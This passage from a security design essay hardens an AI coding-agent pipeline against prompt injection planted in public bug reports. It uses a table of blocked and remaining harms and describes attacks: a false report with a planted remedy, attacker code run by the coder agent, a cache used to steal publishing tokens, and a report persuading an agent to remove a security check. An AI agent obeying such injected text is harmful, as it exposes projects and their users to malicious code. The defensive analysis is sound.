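Suppose a stranger submits the false error report from the earlier example, with its claimed remedy. The triage agent may accept the report as genuine, but the form has no field for a remedy, so the orchestrator never receives one. The coder later reads the same issue and may run the attacker's code, but only on a machine with no network access, passwords or private files. The harness deletes that machine afterwards. The harness also contacts the model's provider from outside the sandbox, so the attacker's code cannot access the API key.

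Only the proposed change leaves the sandbox. An ordinary program rejects the change if it touches instruction files or the CI/CD configuration, so the coder can't leave instructions there for later sessions. The program also sends any new package to a person for approval. The release job starts from clean files and shares no cache with the other jobs, because the attacker used a shared cache to reach Cline's publishing tokens.

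| Agent | Harms now blocked | Harms that remain | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Passing on instructions, leaking private code in comments | Wrong labels, ignored bugs | Written summaries and personal replies |
| Orchestrator | Merging hostile code, sending work to an unsuitable agent | Starting worthless repairs | Flexible responses to unexpected problems |
| Coder | Theft of passwords or private code, installing unapproved packages | Vulnerable or malicious code in the change | Repairs that need private code or a live web search |
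| Reviewer | Approving a change without a person | Missed flaws, rejection of good changes | Fully automatic approval |
| Tester | Theft or damage of shared test data | A pass for harmful code that the tests don't cover | Tests that need real data or outside services |

These blocks depend on a sandbox without serious flaws and on correctly set permissions. The design also takes staff time. In a public project, most repairs start with an outsider's report, so a maintainer has to look at nearly every change. The company could allow automatic merges for tasks its own staff request, provided the agents read only the company's own material. A cap on computing time per issue would limit the resources wasted on worthless repairs.

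The coder now satisfies the Rule of Two because it can no longer access anything sensitive. The pipeline as a whole still has all three properties. It starts with a stranger's text and ends with a signing key and a public release, so a person has to approve the work before the pipeline signs and releases it.

### Wrong decisions that the rules permit

None of these systems can detect when a permitted action is a bad idea. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes a quarantined model return an empty summary, which an agent then sends to the right person by the right route. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options.

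In software, the equivalent is a bug report that persuades the coder to remove a security check, which its permissions allow. The label correctly shows that the request came from outside, but so did most of the legitimate requests. The tests may pass and a reviewer may accept the explanation, which leaves a maintainer to notice that the check was necessary.

Ordinary programs can direct the maintainer's attention by listing deleted tests and flagging bug fixes that have no regression test. They can also require a second reviewer for changes to login or encryption code. These rules catch only the patterns that someone anticipated, and each one adds work to legitimate changes.

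Some bad changes will still get through, so the company also needs to be able to replace a bad release much faster than Cline did.
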